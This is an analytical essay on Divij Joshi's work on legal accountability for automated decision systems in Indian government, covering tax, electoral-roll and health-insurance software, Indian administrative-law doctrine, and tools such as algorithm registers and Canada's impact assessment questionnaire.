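# Divij Joshi's proposals for algorithmic accountability in Indian public administration

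## Divij Joshi's work on automated decisions in Indian government

Divij Joshi is an Indian lawyer and researcher who writes about the software that government bodies in India use to make decisions about people. The income tax department uses such software to pick which returns to examine. Election officials have used it to find supposed duplicate voters and remove them from the rolls, and the national health insurance scheme uses it to flag claims that look fraudulent. Since about 2020 Joshi has argued that agencies owe people the same legal protections when software makes a decision as when an official does, and that agencies using software often withhold these protections.

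Joshi graduated in law from the National Law School of India University, Bangalore, in 2016 and joined a litigation practice in Bombay before turning to research, according to Bot Populi's *Divij Joshi*, an author profile. Takshashila Institution's *Divij Joshi* lists a research fellowship at the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy and a technology policy fellowship at the Mozilla Foundation in 2019–20. He went on to doctoral research in law at University College London under Michael Veale. He also led the research for an international study of algorithmic accountability, according to Centre for Science and Policy's *Divij Joshi*. He completed the doctorate in 2026 with a thesis on how digital platforms and mass data collection are changing the Indian state and economy. POINT's *Divij Joshi*, a conference biography, lists his current post as research fellow in digital societies at ODI Global, a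 London think tank.

### The terms he uses

An algorithm is a series of steps that turns inputs into outputs. Joshi's 2022 book chapter, *Automated Administration*, defines an algorithmic system as one that uses one or more algorithms, usually in software, to produce outputs that someone may use to make a decision. The definition also covers the institution around the software. Two departments could therefore run different systems with the same program, if one lets its officers overrule the result and the other disciplines them for doing so.

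Joshi had used almost the same wording a year earlier as lead researcher on *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), a joint report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership. The report also requires that the system aid or replace a decision process that humans would otherwise carry out. Neither the wording nor this requirement depends on how advanced the software is. Joshi notes that Indian agencies were piloting rule-based programs in tax and healthcare administration in the 1980s. In a rule-based program, a person writes down each rule. A machine-learning program derives patterns from a large body of past records and applies them to new cases, so there may be no written rule to look up.

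Automated decision-making is the use of an algorithmic system to make an official decision or to help an official make one. In India, an official usually takes the final decision, at least on paper, so a definition that covered only fully automatic decisions would miss most of the cases Joshi cares about.

Algorithmic accountability is the duty of those who build, buy or use an algorithmic system to justify it and to face consequences for it. The joint report takes the idea from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration who describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as a ministry or its software vendor, has to explain and justify what it did, and a forum such as a court or legislature can hold it to a standard of conduct. If a ministry publishes a description of its software but no forum can act on it, the ministry has explained itself but accountability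 is incomplete. Algorithmic systems also tend to involve several actors. Joshi gives the example of a program that one firm develops, one agency procures and another agency uses, which makes it hard to assign responsibility for the final decision.

The most obvious forum in India is a court applying administrative law, which limits how government bodies use their powers. There is no single code of administrative law. Judges have built it from English common law and the fundamental rights in Part III of the Constitution, and they apply it through judicial review, examining whether officials acted lawfully, rationally and fairly. Article 14 guarantees equality, which the courts read as also requiring officials to act reasonably. Article 21 protects life and personal liberty. The right to life includes a right to food, as Kishwar and Goyal note in *Automating Exclusion* (2026). Since the judgment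 in *Maneka Gandhi v. Union of India*, any procedure for taking away life or personal liberty must be fair and reasonable, as Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Algorithmic Citizenship* explains.

### The AI Observatory

Joshi's fellowship at Mozilla led to the AI Observatory, which he launched on 18 December 2020 at an online event called "Automated Republic". Hasgeek's page for the event describes the Observatory as an open, interactive toolkit for questioning and challenging the automated systems that Indian government agencies use. After a discussion of the toolkit, a second panel featured people with experience of resisting harmful systems, including the lawyer Vrinda Bhandari, Cori Crider of the British group Foxglove and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch.

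The Mozilla Foundation describes a project in three parts. The first is a catalogue of more than 70 automated decision-making systems used by Indian public agencies, including predictive policing in Delhi, smart-city systems in Bengaluru and welfare algorithms in Telangana.

In the second part, Joshi analysed harms and sorted them into classes such as surveillance and profiling, dispossession, and discrimination, with accompanying case studies. One covers police use of facial recognition without legal authority, and another covers Samagra Vedika, a system that shut people out of welfare they needed. A third covers the Covid-19 contact-tracing app Aarogya Setu and its role in opaque decisions about who could travel where.

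Mozilla was publicising its own fellow's work, and the figure of 70 needs some care. It is a count of systems and doesn't measure how many people each one affected or how often its outputs were wrong, so the argument that they caused harm depends on the case studies. But it does show that by 2020 automated decisions had spread well beyond a few pilot projects, across policing, city management and welfare.

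The third part offers two remedies, transparency and accountability, and Joshi wanted both in law. According to Mozilla Foundation, disclosure lets citizens and independent watchdogs find out whether and how a system is failing, and agencies and companies can then answer for the harm. In Bovens's terms, this account makes the actors clear enough but not the forum. It identifies no statute, court or regulator that would impose the consequences, and no procedure for obtaining the disclosure. Hasgeek's event page says the project also explores "participatory accountability" but does not define the term.

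At the launch, Joshi complained that agencies were developing these systems in a "regulatory vacuum". Taken literally, this would conflict with his later writing, which insists that a long line of Indian court decisions already governs official conduct, whatever tools the official uses. The two positions are consistent if he meant that there were no rules specific to algorithmic systems. On this reading, general law covered the systems, but hardly anyone was applying it to them.

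### Three later texts

The joint report came out in August 2021. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which both study the social effects of data and AI, commissioned it with the Open Government Partnership, an alliance of national and local governments that works with civil society. Open Government Partnership's *Algorithmic Accountability for the Public Sector* announced the project and promised practical guidance for policymakers and the bureaucrats who would have to carry out accountability policies. Joshi was lead researcher, under project leads from each of the three organisations. The findings are therefore those of the institutions, and Joshi may not personally recommend all of them for India.

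What the report does is compare policy tools. It sorts them into eight kinds:

- principles and guidelines
- prohibitions and moratoria
- public transparency, including registers
- impact assessments
- audits and regulatory inspection
- independent oversight bodies
- rights to a hearing and an appeal
- procurement conditions

Most of the study's examples come from Europe and North America, because governments there had implemented more such policies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership acknowledge that the study lacks important perspectives from the Global South, and the only Indian policy in their executive summary is Tamil Nadu's, on the safe and ethical use of AI. They also decline to judge conclusively which tools work, because most of the policies were only two or three years old. Readers can choose from the options listed, but the list doesn't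 amount to a package for India.

Joshi wrote the chapter *Automated Administration* in his own name and about India alone. It appeared online on 21 September 2022 in the volume *The Philosophy and Law of Information Regulation in India*. The chapter uses the tax, voter and health insurance systems as case studies and assesses them against existing Indian doctrine on delegated power, discretion and fair hearings. Joshi concludes that the systems fall short of important legal criteria, but calls this a bare assessment of a sample.

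Joshi argues that a legal response would probably have to come from the higher courts, because Indian administrative law is largely uncodified and rooted in the Constitution. Judges made most of this law, so they can extend it, without waiting for Parliament, to decisions that rely on software. He leaves some of the hardest questions to the courts: whether the law should give bureaucratic efficiency more room at the expense of individual hearings, and whether officials should have wider discretion now that large information systems have enlarged what the state can do.

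Law School Policy Review (2026) argues that Indian standards of judicial review, which judges designed to catch human irrationality, are failing to reach the internal logic of automated systems. If so, court challenges can work only if judges can learn how the software reached its result, which would require the tools in the 2021 report or something like them. Joshi partly acknowledges this problem in the chapter, conceding that a person who suspects bias in a system would struggle to prove it while agencies keep its workings secret.

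Joshi's most general text is the journal article *AI governance in India*, published online in June 2024. It examines the Indian government's AI policy as a question of economic power. Official documents, such as the 2018 national AI strategy from the government think tank NITI Aayog, treat data about Indians as raw material for industry and favour ethics guidelines and self-regulation over enforceable rights. The article also criticises the outsourcing of public decisions to private vendors. The Essex Artificial Intelligence Policy Observatory for the World of Work cites it to show that India has no regulation dealing directly or exclusively with AI.

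Joshi calls his argument in *AI governance in India* "diagnostic rather than prescriptive". The article ends by calling for democratic participation in technology policy and for a reorientation of administrative and constitutional law, and of regulatory institutions such as data protection and competition law. It proposes no clauses, timetable or new authority.

Joshi's proposals are spread across the four works rather than set out in a bill that a legislator could introduce, and they call on different people to act. The Observatory's remedies need legislation. Many of the tools in the joint report need only an executive order or a contract, and the chapter's doctrines need a litigant and a judge. The article's agenda would need all of these and a change in economic policy. The proposals are compatible, and it seems fair to read them as one broad position, but anyone who presents them as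 a single programme is supplying some of the connections between them.

### Why data protection law is not enough

The Indian debate about government databases developed largely around Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme, and lawyers, judges and policymakers came to treat the whole subject as a privacy issue. Joshi accepts that privacy and data protection law should inform the rules for algorithmic systems, but he finds it insufficient when a bureaucracy uses them, because automation changes how much judgment officials exercise in applying a statute and what procedure they follow before they decide.

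Data protection law mostly concerns whether a person consented to the collection of their information, what purpose it serves, and how much of it an agency may gather. An agency could meet all these requirements and still make an unlawful decision. Suppose a welfare office holds accurate records, collected with consent to check eligibility, and a program uses them to cancel a widow's pension before anyone has told her or heard her side. The lack of a hearing gives her a strong complaint under administrative law, but she has little to complain of under data protection law.

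Joshi wrote the chapter before Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023. He has since criticised the act too, arguing in *AI governance in India* that it substantially weakens rights over personal data, exempts various kinds of government data processing and allows the central government to add more exemptions. Section 17(2)(a) lets the government exempt any of its agencies from all the act's provisions, according to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *The Indian Puttaswamy Judgments*, and exempt agencies need not follow the safeguards on consent, purpose or collection. Even agencies without an exemption face few demands about automation. *DPDPA gaps delay privacy promise*, an opinion piece in Deccan Herald, faults the act for containing neither a right to an explanation nor a right against solely automated decisions.

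These arguments are separate and differ in strength. Parliament could fix the weaknesses of the 2023 act by amending it. The chapter's argument is meant to hold even against a strong act, but a fair reply to Joshi is that data protection statutes can contain procedural rights. The joint report treats the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as the most prominent source of rights to notice, a hearing and an explanation of automated decisions. The American scholar Paul Schwartz, whose 1991 work Joshi discusses with evident respect, wanted to use data protection regulation, along with independent oversight, to build procedural safeguards into computerised administration. India could likewise give the pensioner a right to a hearing in its own act.

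The reply is only partly convincing. Some of the European rules apply only to decisions that are solely automated, and the joint report criticises this limit because it ignores how officials and software interact. The same limit in Indian law would exclude many decisions in which an official approves the software's output. Even a generous right over personal data could not settle whether Parliament had validly allowed the tax department to delegate part of its judgment to a program, because that depends on the limits that administrative law places on delegated power.

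## How Indian administrative law limits automated decisions

Joshi's 2022 chapter bases its legal analysis on *Tata Cellular v. Union of India*, a 1994 judgment in which the Supreme Court set out three grounds for overturning an official act: illegality, where the official goes beyond a statutory power or fails to give effect to it; irrationality; and unfair procedure. These grounds apply whether or not the official used a computer. Joshi cites 2004 guidance from Australia's Administrative Review Council as an early example of the same view. The Council told agencies to check automated systems against lawfulness, fairness, rationality, openness and efficiency.

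### The three systems

Parliament amended the Income Tax Act in 2020 to make assessment "faceless". An automated allocation tool picks returns for scrutiny and sends them to an assessment centre. An officer there drafts an assessment, and an automated examination tool checks the draft before the taxpayer hears the result. Neither the act nor the tax board's rules list the factors the tools must consider.

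The voter case began with a "purification" programme that the Election Commission of India launched in 2015. Its software compared voter lists with Aadhaar records and treated two voter entries that matched one Aadhaar record as duplicates. In 2018 Srinivas Kodali, an independent researcher, petitioned the Telangana High Court, alleging that the commission had deleted 2.7 million voters in Telangana and 1.9 million in Andhra Pradesh. According to official figures reported by The Hindu, Telangana's roll fell from 28.2 million voters in 2014 to 26.0 million in 2016, a net drop of 2.16 million. New registrations would offset some deletions, so this drop is compatible with the petition. The figures do not show how many of the people removed were entitled to vote.

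PMJAY, the national health insurance scheme for poor households, uses machine learning to look for suspicious claims in transactions, scanned documents and clinical notes. If the software flags apparent fraud, this can trigger an investigation, which can end in rejection of the claim and disciplinary action. This is the least documented of the three cases, as Joshi cites no lawsuit over it and no patient or hospital that the software wrongly flagged.

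The Election Commission has since gone much further. In June 2025 it ordered a Special Intensive Revision, which rebuilds the electoral roll from fresh forms, first in Bihar and then in other states. During the second phase it began using software that compared voters' forms with rolls more than 20 years old and flagged "logical discrepancies". According to The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative newsroom, the software initially flagged 1.31 crore voters in West Bengal (about 17 per cent of the state's voters) and 2.35 crore in Madhya Pradesh (about 41 per cent). Joshi's chapter predates the revision, so the applications of his tests to it below are not his.

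### Vague delegation of power

Parliament can leave decisions to officials, but it has to give them some guidance. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes so vague that nothing in them restrained arbitrary enforcement. Joshi argues that the tax amendment may fail this test, because it authorises "suitable technological tools, including artificial intelligence and machine learning" and says almost nothing about how they should work. A claimant would need only the text of the amendment to make this argument, even if the software were secret.

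This is probably one of Joshi's weaker arguments. He relies on *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, in which the court struck down a criminal offence covering online speech. The tax tools select files and check drafts, and a court could well find enough guidance in the rest of the act, which still determines what a person owes.

The problem in the voter case is that no statute mentions the software. The Representation of the People Act 1950 gives electoral registration officers the power to correct and delete entries. Kodali argued that a program had taken over their job without legal authority. In *Srinivas Kodali vs The Election Commission Of India* (2022), the Telangana High Court recorded the commission's reply that its software is "not a decision making system". The commission said the program shows officers "demographically similar entries", and the officers then follow the legal procedure.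 If that is accurate, nobody delegated the officers' power, and the claimant has to show what officers did in practice.

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, explains what goes wrong here better in her 2008 article *Technological Due Process*. American administrative law gives the public notice and a chance to comment when an agency makes a rule, and gives an individual notice and a hearing when the agency applies it. Programmers who turn a policy into code partly make the rule and partly apply it, and the agency may offer neither set of protections. Joshi (2020) explains in *‘Technological Due Process’* that Citron's concern is that code fixes policy without public input and leaves no room for discretion. In the voter case, someone had to decide how similar two entries must be before the software flagged them. That choice worked like a rule about who came under suspicion, and voters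 had no say in it.

### Fettering of discretion

An official who has discretion must use it. The official cannot delegate it without legal authority, blindly obey another body, or adopt a procedure that prevents consideration of the individual case. Joshi draws on the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, who argues that machine-learning tools can breach the English version of this rule.

Joshi sees a clear violation where software makes and carries out a decision alone. That conclusion seems too quick, since a statute can remove discretion. Parliament said that the tax examination tool was meant "to reduce the scope of discretion", and an officer who follows the tool may be doing what the law requires. The taxpayer would then have to challenge the statute.

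More often, an official signs off on what the software produced, and the claimant has to prove that the signature was a formality. Joshi infers this in the voter case from the number of deletions and the time available. He doesn't show his calculation, but a rough estimate supports him. If officers removed 27 lakh Telangana voters over two years, and each of the state's 119 constituencies had one registration officer, each officer made about 31 deletions a day, including weekends. Each deletion could require notice and a chance to object. Officers have assistants, and many entries must have belonged to people who had died or moved, so the figure makes automation bias likely but can't prove that an officer failed to consider any particular voter.

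The current revision has produced more direct evidence. The Reporters' Collective found that the commission told officers in West Bengal to apply their minds to each flagged case, but officers facing impossible deadlines printed notices in bulk and signed them. Hindustan Times' *‘Notices going almost mechanically’* (2026) reports that a Supreme Court bench made a similar complaint in September 2026, after hearing that the process had flagged over 33 lakh voters in Delhi. But a notice only opens an enquiry, and the commission can argue that a careful hearing afterwards cures a mechanical notice. A claimant would therefore also need evidence about the hearings.

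For decisions in which an official considers the software's output along with other evidence, Joshi turns to *State v. Loomis*, an American case about COMPAS, a commercial program that scores offenders' risk of reoffending. Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is about sentencing, though Joshi says it concerned bail. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent, and the trial judge mentioned his high risk scores when ruling out probation. Loomis objected that the vendor's secrecy stopped him from checking the scores' accuracy. The court applied due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure, and found no violation, provided that judges observed limits on how they used the scores. Joshi wrongly says that the court thought the scores too far removed from individual decisions for due process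 to apply. The court also required written warnings about the tool's limitations, as ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported.

Joshi is right that the outcome of Loomis's case depended on a distinction between considering a score and relying on it, and he complains that the court left this unclear. The judgment does offer a workable test. The trial judge had independent reasons for the sentence and said it would have been the same without the scores. But any official can claim afterwards that a score made no difference. A voter would be in a stronger position than Loomis if a software match was the only thing against them, because the officer would have no independent reason to cite.

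### Irrelevant facts and irrational decisions

Indian courts borrowed their main test of irrationality from the English *Wednesbury* case. A decision fails if it outrageously defies logic or moral standards, or if the official considered irrelevant facts or ignored relevant ones. Joshi cites the legal scholar Marion Oswald's argument that predictive tools change what it means for a fact to be relevant and for an official to give reasons.

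His main example is the health insurance software. Hypothetically, it could use people's social media behaviour to predict fraud, or learn from past records that people with a certain disability were more likely to cheat. Social media behaviour has little or no bearing on a hospital claim, and the inference about disability would be based on correlation, not cause. Nothing in the chapter suggests that the real system does either. A claimant would have to find out what data it uses, which the government has not published.

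The voter revision is easier to test because journalists obtained the rules. The software flagged a voter if the age gap with a parent fell outside 15 to 45 years, or if a grandparent was less than 40 years older. If a woman had a child at 19 and that child became a parent at 20, both parental gaps would be permitted, but the software would flag the grandchild because the grandmother is only 39 years older. A judge could see this inconsistency without statistics. Such a flag might justify questioning a voter, but it is hardly a rational basis for deleting one.

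The duplicate-matching software has a worse problem, because the commission itself told the Supreme Court that the software's results were variable and that many suspected matches were not duplicates. The commission dropped the software in Bihar, but The Reporters' Collective reported that it then brought duplicate detection back in 12 states without the ground verification its own manual required. An agency that deleted people based on a tool it had called unreliable would be ignoring a plainly relevant fact.

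### Bias

A claimant can establish bias by showing that a reasonable person who knew the relevant information would have thought it likely, without proving that the decision-maker was actually biased. Courts have mostly applied this rule to officials with a personal or financial interest in the outcome. Joshi would extend it to software that inherits prejudices about caste, class, gender or sexuality from historical records, but he admits it is unclear how a court would analyse such a claim.

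The rule against bias is an awkward fit for software because it concerns whether the decision-maker came to the case with an open mind, whereas bias in software usually means that its errors fall more heavily on one group. The constitutional guarantees of equality and non-discrimination, which Joshi also invokes, seem a better fit. Either way, the claimant needs data. Software that matches names would probably flag more people in communities where a few names are common, and Kodali's petition invoked Article 15's ban on discrimination. But the High Court's order contains no breakdown of deletions by community, which the argument needs to succeed.

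### A fair hearing

A person whose rights are at stake is entitled to be notified, to see the evidence, and to respond to it before the decision. In some cases the official must also give reasons. Joshi takes the wider rationale from Paul Schwartz, who wanted computerised administration to be accurate and efficient but also to respect people's dignity. Schwartz proposed rights to notice, access to information, justification and appeal.

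Taxpayers have successfully challenged assessments made without a personal hearing. The Income Tax Act originally provided that a taxpayer facing a changed assessment "may" ask for one. The Delhi High Court held that this wording did not allow the department to ignore a request, according to Taxmann's *Not providing personal hearing in faceless assessment is a violation*. The section now requires the department to grant a hearing by video if the taxpayer asks for one, according to Taxheal's *Assessment Order Quashed*. In the case that article describes, officials scheduled a hearing for 25 March 2025 but issued the final order eight days earlier. Section 273 of the new Income-tax Act corresponds to the old provision, according to Nathani's *Assessment Without Personal Hearing Invalid* (2026).

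Breaches continue in 2026. Singh (2026) reports in *Section 144B* that in January the Bombay High Court found a breach of natural justice because the department had not disclosed the basis of its notice, an alleged gap between purchase and import prices. Taxheal reports that in June the Calcutta High Court allowed a taxpayer who had been denied a hearing to come to it without first using the statutory appeal. The taxpayers in these cases could win by showing what the department had failed to send or hear, without proving anything about the allocation or examination tools.

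Kodali was much less successful, as the Telangana High Court closed his case on 21 April 2022 without applying any of these tests to the software. The judges said that he had no documentary proof of mass deletions, that much time had passed since 2018, and that anyone removed could apply to go back on the roll. They refused to order a forensic audit or the release of the source code or a log of deletions. Their first reason is close to circular, since the log would have been the proof. Their last reason replaces a voter's right to be heard before removal with a chance to apply for reinstatement afterwards. Joshi's chapter describes the petition but not this outcome.

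Kodali appealed, and the Supreme Court of India issued notice to the Election Commission in December 2022 (*Srinivas Kodali versus The Election Commission of India*, 2022). The court does not appear to have decided the appeal.

In *Association For Democratic Reforms versus Election Commission of India* (2026), decided on 27 May, the Supreme Court of India upheld the revision in Bihar and clarified the law on deletions. It read Rule 21A of the 1960 electoral rules as requiring notice and a hearing before an officer deletes an existing voter, and held that the commission's guidelines preserved both in substance. An officer who doubts a voter's eligibility must issue a notice, make an enquiry and give a reasoned order.

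Petitioners had relied on *Lal Babu Hussein*, an earlier decision under which existing entries are presumed valid and officers must tell a voter why they are suspicious. The court held that this presumption did not prevent a general re-verification, though officers must still follow due process and have cogent material to displace an entry.

Practice falls short of this. The News Minute's *ECI has no record of what constitutes ‘logical discrepancy’ in SIR* reported that in August 2026 the commission replied to an information request that it held no definition of the term. Some notices had told voters only that officials had detected a logical discrepancy, which nobody can rebut without more detail. On 5 October, the Telangana High Court asked the commission why it had excluded a voter without notice, in a case challenging an "AI-based" process (Prasad, *Telangana SIR*, 2026). Later that month,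 the Supreme Court made clear that it had not upheld the use of the discrepancy category, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court questions Election Commission on use of Form 6* (2026).

### Rights to an explanation

Joshi finds that Indian law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but does require them for some decisions. He cites *Kranti Associates v. Masood Ahmed Khan* (2010), among other authorities, for the requirement that reasons connect the relevant facts to the decision, so that the affected person can understand it and a higher court can review it. A message such as "system error" would therefore be inadequate. Sharma, in *The Ghost in the Administrative Machine*, suggests that a notice cancelling someone's welfare should instead state what triggered the cancellation, such as an income mismatch in the tax databases.

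Article 22 of the European Union's GDPR gives people a qualified right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Chaudhary (2026), in *Constitution Never Approved Algorithmic Governance*, argues that Indians are considerably worse off without an equivalent. But Article 22 might not have helped the voters in Kodali's petition, because an officer formally makes each deletion. Indian natural justice does not require a decision to be solely automated before its protections apply. France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 is a closer model for India, because it covers individual decisions based on an algorithm even when an official signs them. The agency must disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main rules and how it applied them.

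India's 2023 data protection act contains nothing similar. It lets the state process personal data without consent to provide benefits, licences and other services. Sharma argues that it therefore bypasses the notice that normally accompanies a request for consent. People can ask an agency to correct their data, but they have no right to learn which record led to the decision, so a pensioner might have to guess which of several databases was wrong.

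Chaudhary proposes a right to human review and to contest an automated outcome before it takes effect. The proposal includes disclosure of the kinds of factors used, but not necessarily the source code. For the voters in Kodali's petition, the timing would matter most, because an appeal after polling day can restore a name to the electoral roll but comes too late for that person to vote in that election.

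### Can the higher courts do this work?

Sharma explains why judges applying *Wednesbury* review may be unable to examine a model's logic. A judge can normally call for the official's file notes. The nearest equivalent in a machine-learning system is a set of statistical weights, and a judge cannot say whether a classification was reasonable without knowing how the model classified people.

Judges do not have to understand the model if they make the agency justify the decision. An agency that cannot explain why it cancelled a benefit has failed to give reasons, whether the cause is mathematical complexity or a missing file. Sharma builds on this by proposing that courts presume arbitrariness once a claimant shows systematic exclusion or an unexplained denial. The state would then have to rebut that presumption with audits and logs. *Bridges* (2020) is a partial British precedent, in which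 the Court of Appeal ruled against police who could not show that their facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. That ruling rested partly on a specific equality duty for public bodies, so Indian judges would have to derive a similar duty from the Constitution. *Automated State Action in India* suggests protective disclosure to the court when an agency pleads confidentiality.

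This reply works well for the tax and voter cases, where officials have most of the missing information but won't share it. It is less convincing for the health insurance software. If a hospital learns only that its claims resemble past frauds, it has little to respond to at a hearing. Claimants also cannot yet count on a reversed burden of proof, which Sharma presents as a new doctrine.

Judicial deference is a further obstacle. In the Bihar case the Supreme Court of India declined to consider whether the commission had chosen the best method, citing the commission's expertise and constitutional role. Its final judgment also came six months after the election. Its interim orders did more good. In August 2025, while the revision was still under way, the judges made the commission publish the names of about 65 lakh people missing from the draft roll, with reasons. In January 2026 they ordered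 it to display the names of flagged voters in West Bengal and let those affected submit documents and objections. There were then 1.25 crore flagged voters in the state, according to News On AIR's *SC directs ECI to display names of voters under logical discrepancies* (2026). Ten days after that order, in another on hearings and receipts for documents, the Supreme Court of India (2026) said it expected the commission to follow the same procedure in every state under revision.

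Joshi looks to judges for reform, but the claimants in these cases did best when they could enforce a written procedure. Taxpayers could cite a section of the Income Tax Act that provides for a hearing, and voters could cite Rule 21A. Joshi identifies no comparable text for patients and hospitals accused on the basis of the insurance software, so they would have to persuade a judge to derive a procedure from general principles.

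## Registers, impact assessments and audits

A voter or pensioner who challenges an automated decision in court usually knows far less about the software than the agency that runs it. Three of the tools in the 2021 joint report could narrow that gap before anyone sues. An algorithm register is a public list of the systems a government uses, with information on each. In an algorithmic impact assessment, an agency studies a system's likely harms, usually before using it. In an audit, someone tests the system or inspects how the agency runs it.

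### How the 2021 study worked

The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership compiled a database of more than 40 algorithmic accountability policies from more than 20 national and local governments. They interviewed officials and civil society members who had worked closely on such policies in Britain, the Netherlands, France, New Zealand, Canada and Chile, and in the cities of Amsterdam and New York. They also drew on earlier empirical studies, a workshop with governments carrying out such commitments, and a private roundtable at RightsCon 2021.

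Apart from how new the policies are and how few cases come from the Global South, the report's main weakness is its reliance on people who run the policies. They can explain why departments ignored a form, but they are less able to say whether the form prevented any wrong decisions. The report concedes that evidence of impact is limited. It also leaves out whistleblowing and investigative journalism, although journalists obtained the rules of the voter software in India.

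The study identifies six conditions for success:

1. binding law and clear incentives inside institutions, backed by pressure from the media and civil society
2. clear definitions that all departments share
3. a scope that neither misses harmful systems nor sweeps in harmless ones
4. disclosure that is detailed and suited to its audience
5. public participation, with time and money to support it
6. coordination between departments and levels of government

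The team based these judgements on interviews and documents, and nobody has tested them statistically. The first and fourth seem to matter most for India.

Binding law can set penalties for breaching a duty and let outside inspectors enforce it. It can also build the duty into procedures that officials already follow, such as public consultation on a new rule. Most governments in the study had instead used voluntary commitments or executive orders, because legislation is slow and depends on political will. New Zealand's Algorithm Charter is voluntary, and campaigners wanted Parliament to enact it. In the Indian voter revision, officers signed notices in bulk despite an instruction to consider each flagged case, which shows why campaigners might want a binding law.

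Different audiences need different information. A programmer could use source code to check whether the voter software applied its age-gap rule correctly, but a flagged voter needs to know which relative's age looked wrong. According to the study, Amsterdam and Helsinki designed their registers for critical readers in civil society, while France used plain-language audio-visual explanations to reach the people affected. Specialists can also pass on what they learn. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published an account of a Canadian immigration lawyer who reads published impact assessments to understand how software affects his clients' cases.

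### Registers

An agency first has to decide which of its systems belong in the register. It then describes each one in a standard form, publishes the description and should update it when the system changes. When Amsterdam and Helsinki launched their registers in 2020, each entry covered the data a system used, its operating logic and its governance, according to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers*. Amsterdam's first entries included a program that estimated the probability that a holiday rental was illegal.

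Amsterdam merged its algorithm register into the Dutch national one on 1 January 2025 (Digital Government, *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success*, 2026). The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 algorithm descriptions from all levels of government on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July. Amsterdam had 69, while many other municipalities had none. The interior ministry wants 1,600 by the end of the year.

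These totals are a poor measure of coverage, because nobody has a full count of the algorithms in use. The best check is the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), which asked 70 central government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, and only 5 per cent were in the register. The gap is less serious than the 5 per cent figure suggests, because 167 systems were experimental and about two-thirds mainly served internal processes. But in August 2025 the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that registration was still insufficient and left high-risk uses without adequate oversight, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

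Dutch agencies have no general statutory duty to register their algorithms. The legal study *Netherlands* (2026) notes that the country doesn't even have a national act defining automated administrative decisions. The pressure to register comes from within the administration. Papers of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, show that the infrastructure ministry told its units to register all high-risk systems in 2025 and every system with a significant impact by 2026. Missing a deadline may embarrass the minister, but it gives no remedy to the people affected by a unit's software.

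Entries can also lack detail. In March 2026, the Algorithm Register contained a general Amsterdam entry on software that recognises objects and patterns, with the impact assessment field left blank. The interior ministry checks that entries are correct and readable, and has asked the central government's audit service to study how consistently agencies complete them.

Helsinki still has its own register, the City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki*, which lists nine systems. Eight are chatbots, one of them no longer in use, and the ninth moves books between libraries. None of them decides whether someone gets a benefit or faces an investigation, and the list does not show whether the city has no such systems or has left them out. In Finland, such systems are more likely to be found at Kela, the national benefits agency, which says it uses AI when making decisions on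 benefits. Kela (2026) announced a register of all its AI applications in February.

The first benefit of a register in India would be modest, since people would learn only that a system exists. Joshi's Observatory had to assemble its catalogue from outside government. An official register would move that work to the agencies, which already know what they have bought. An entry would help a litigant only if it also stated the legal authority for the system, the records it compares and what an official does with the result, all of which the Telangana voters would have needed.

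### Canada's impact assessment

Canada goes further than the Dutch register by tying disclosure to a set of duties. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the senior official responsible for a programme must complete and publish an impact assessment before an automated system goes live. The directive is an internal government policy that binds departments, not an act of Parliament.

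The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to software that gives an officer a score, a summary or the results of data matching, even if the officer makes the final decision. The Indian Election Commission's defence that its software is "not a decision making system" would therefore fail under the directive. The directive does not cover a program that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age.

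It is also narrow because it covers about 97 federal institutions and exempts some important ones, including the Canada Revenue Agency and the Office of the Chief Electoral Officer. If India copied these exemptions, its rules would leave out the tax and voter software and cover only one of the three systems in Joshi's chapter, the fraud detection in the health insurance scheme.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire. The current version, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions that measure risk and 41 that measure mitigation, the steps a department has taken to manage the risk. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points, and the mitigation answers to a score of at most 77. If the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of its maximum, the department deducts 15 per cent from the raw score; otherwise the raw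 score stands. The result, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, puts the system in one of four levels: up to 25 per cent is Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50 is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 is Level III (high) and 76 or more is Level IV (very high).

Suppose an Indian state buys a program that checks pension recipients against tax, vehicle and land records and flags those who look too well off. An officer then decides whether to stop their pensions. The system and the scores below are invented, except for the maximum scores, which come from the Canadian tool.

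| Risk area | Maximum | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 52 | 32 |
| Data | 55 | 32 |
| Total | 169 | 96 |

The raw score of 96 is 56.8 per cent of the maximum. If the state scores 50 of the 77 mitigation points, or 65 per cent, it gets no deduction and the system is at Level III. If the state then improves its consultation, appeals and record-keeping and scores 62 points, just over the 80 per cent threshold, a new assessment would deduct 14.4 points from the raw score. This would leave 81.6 points, or 48.3 per cent of the maximum, and the system would drop to Level II.

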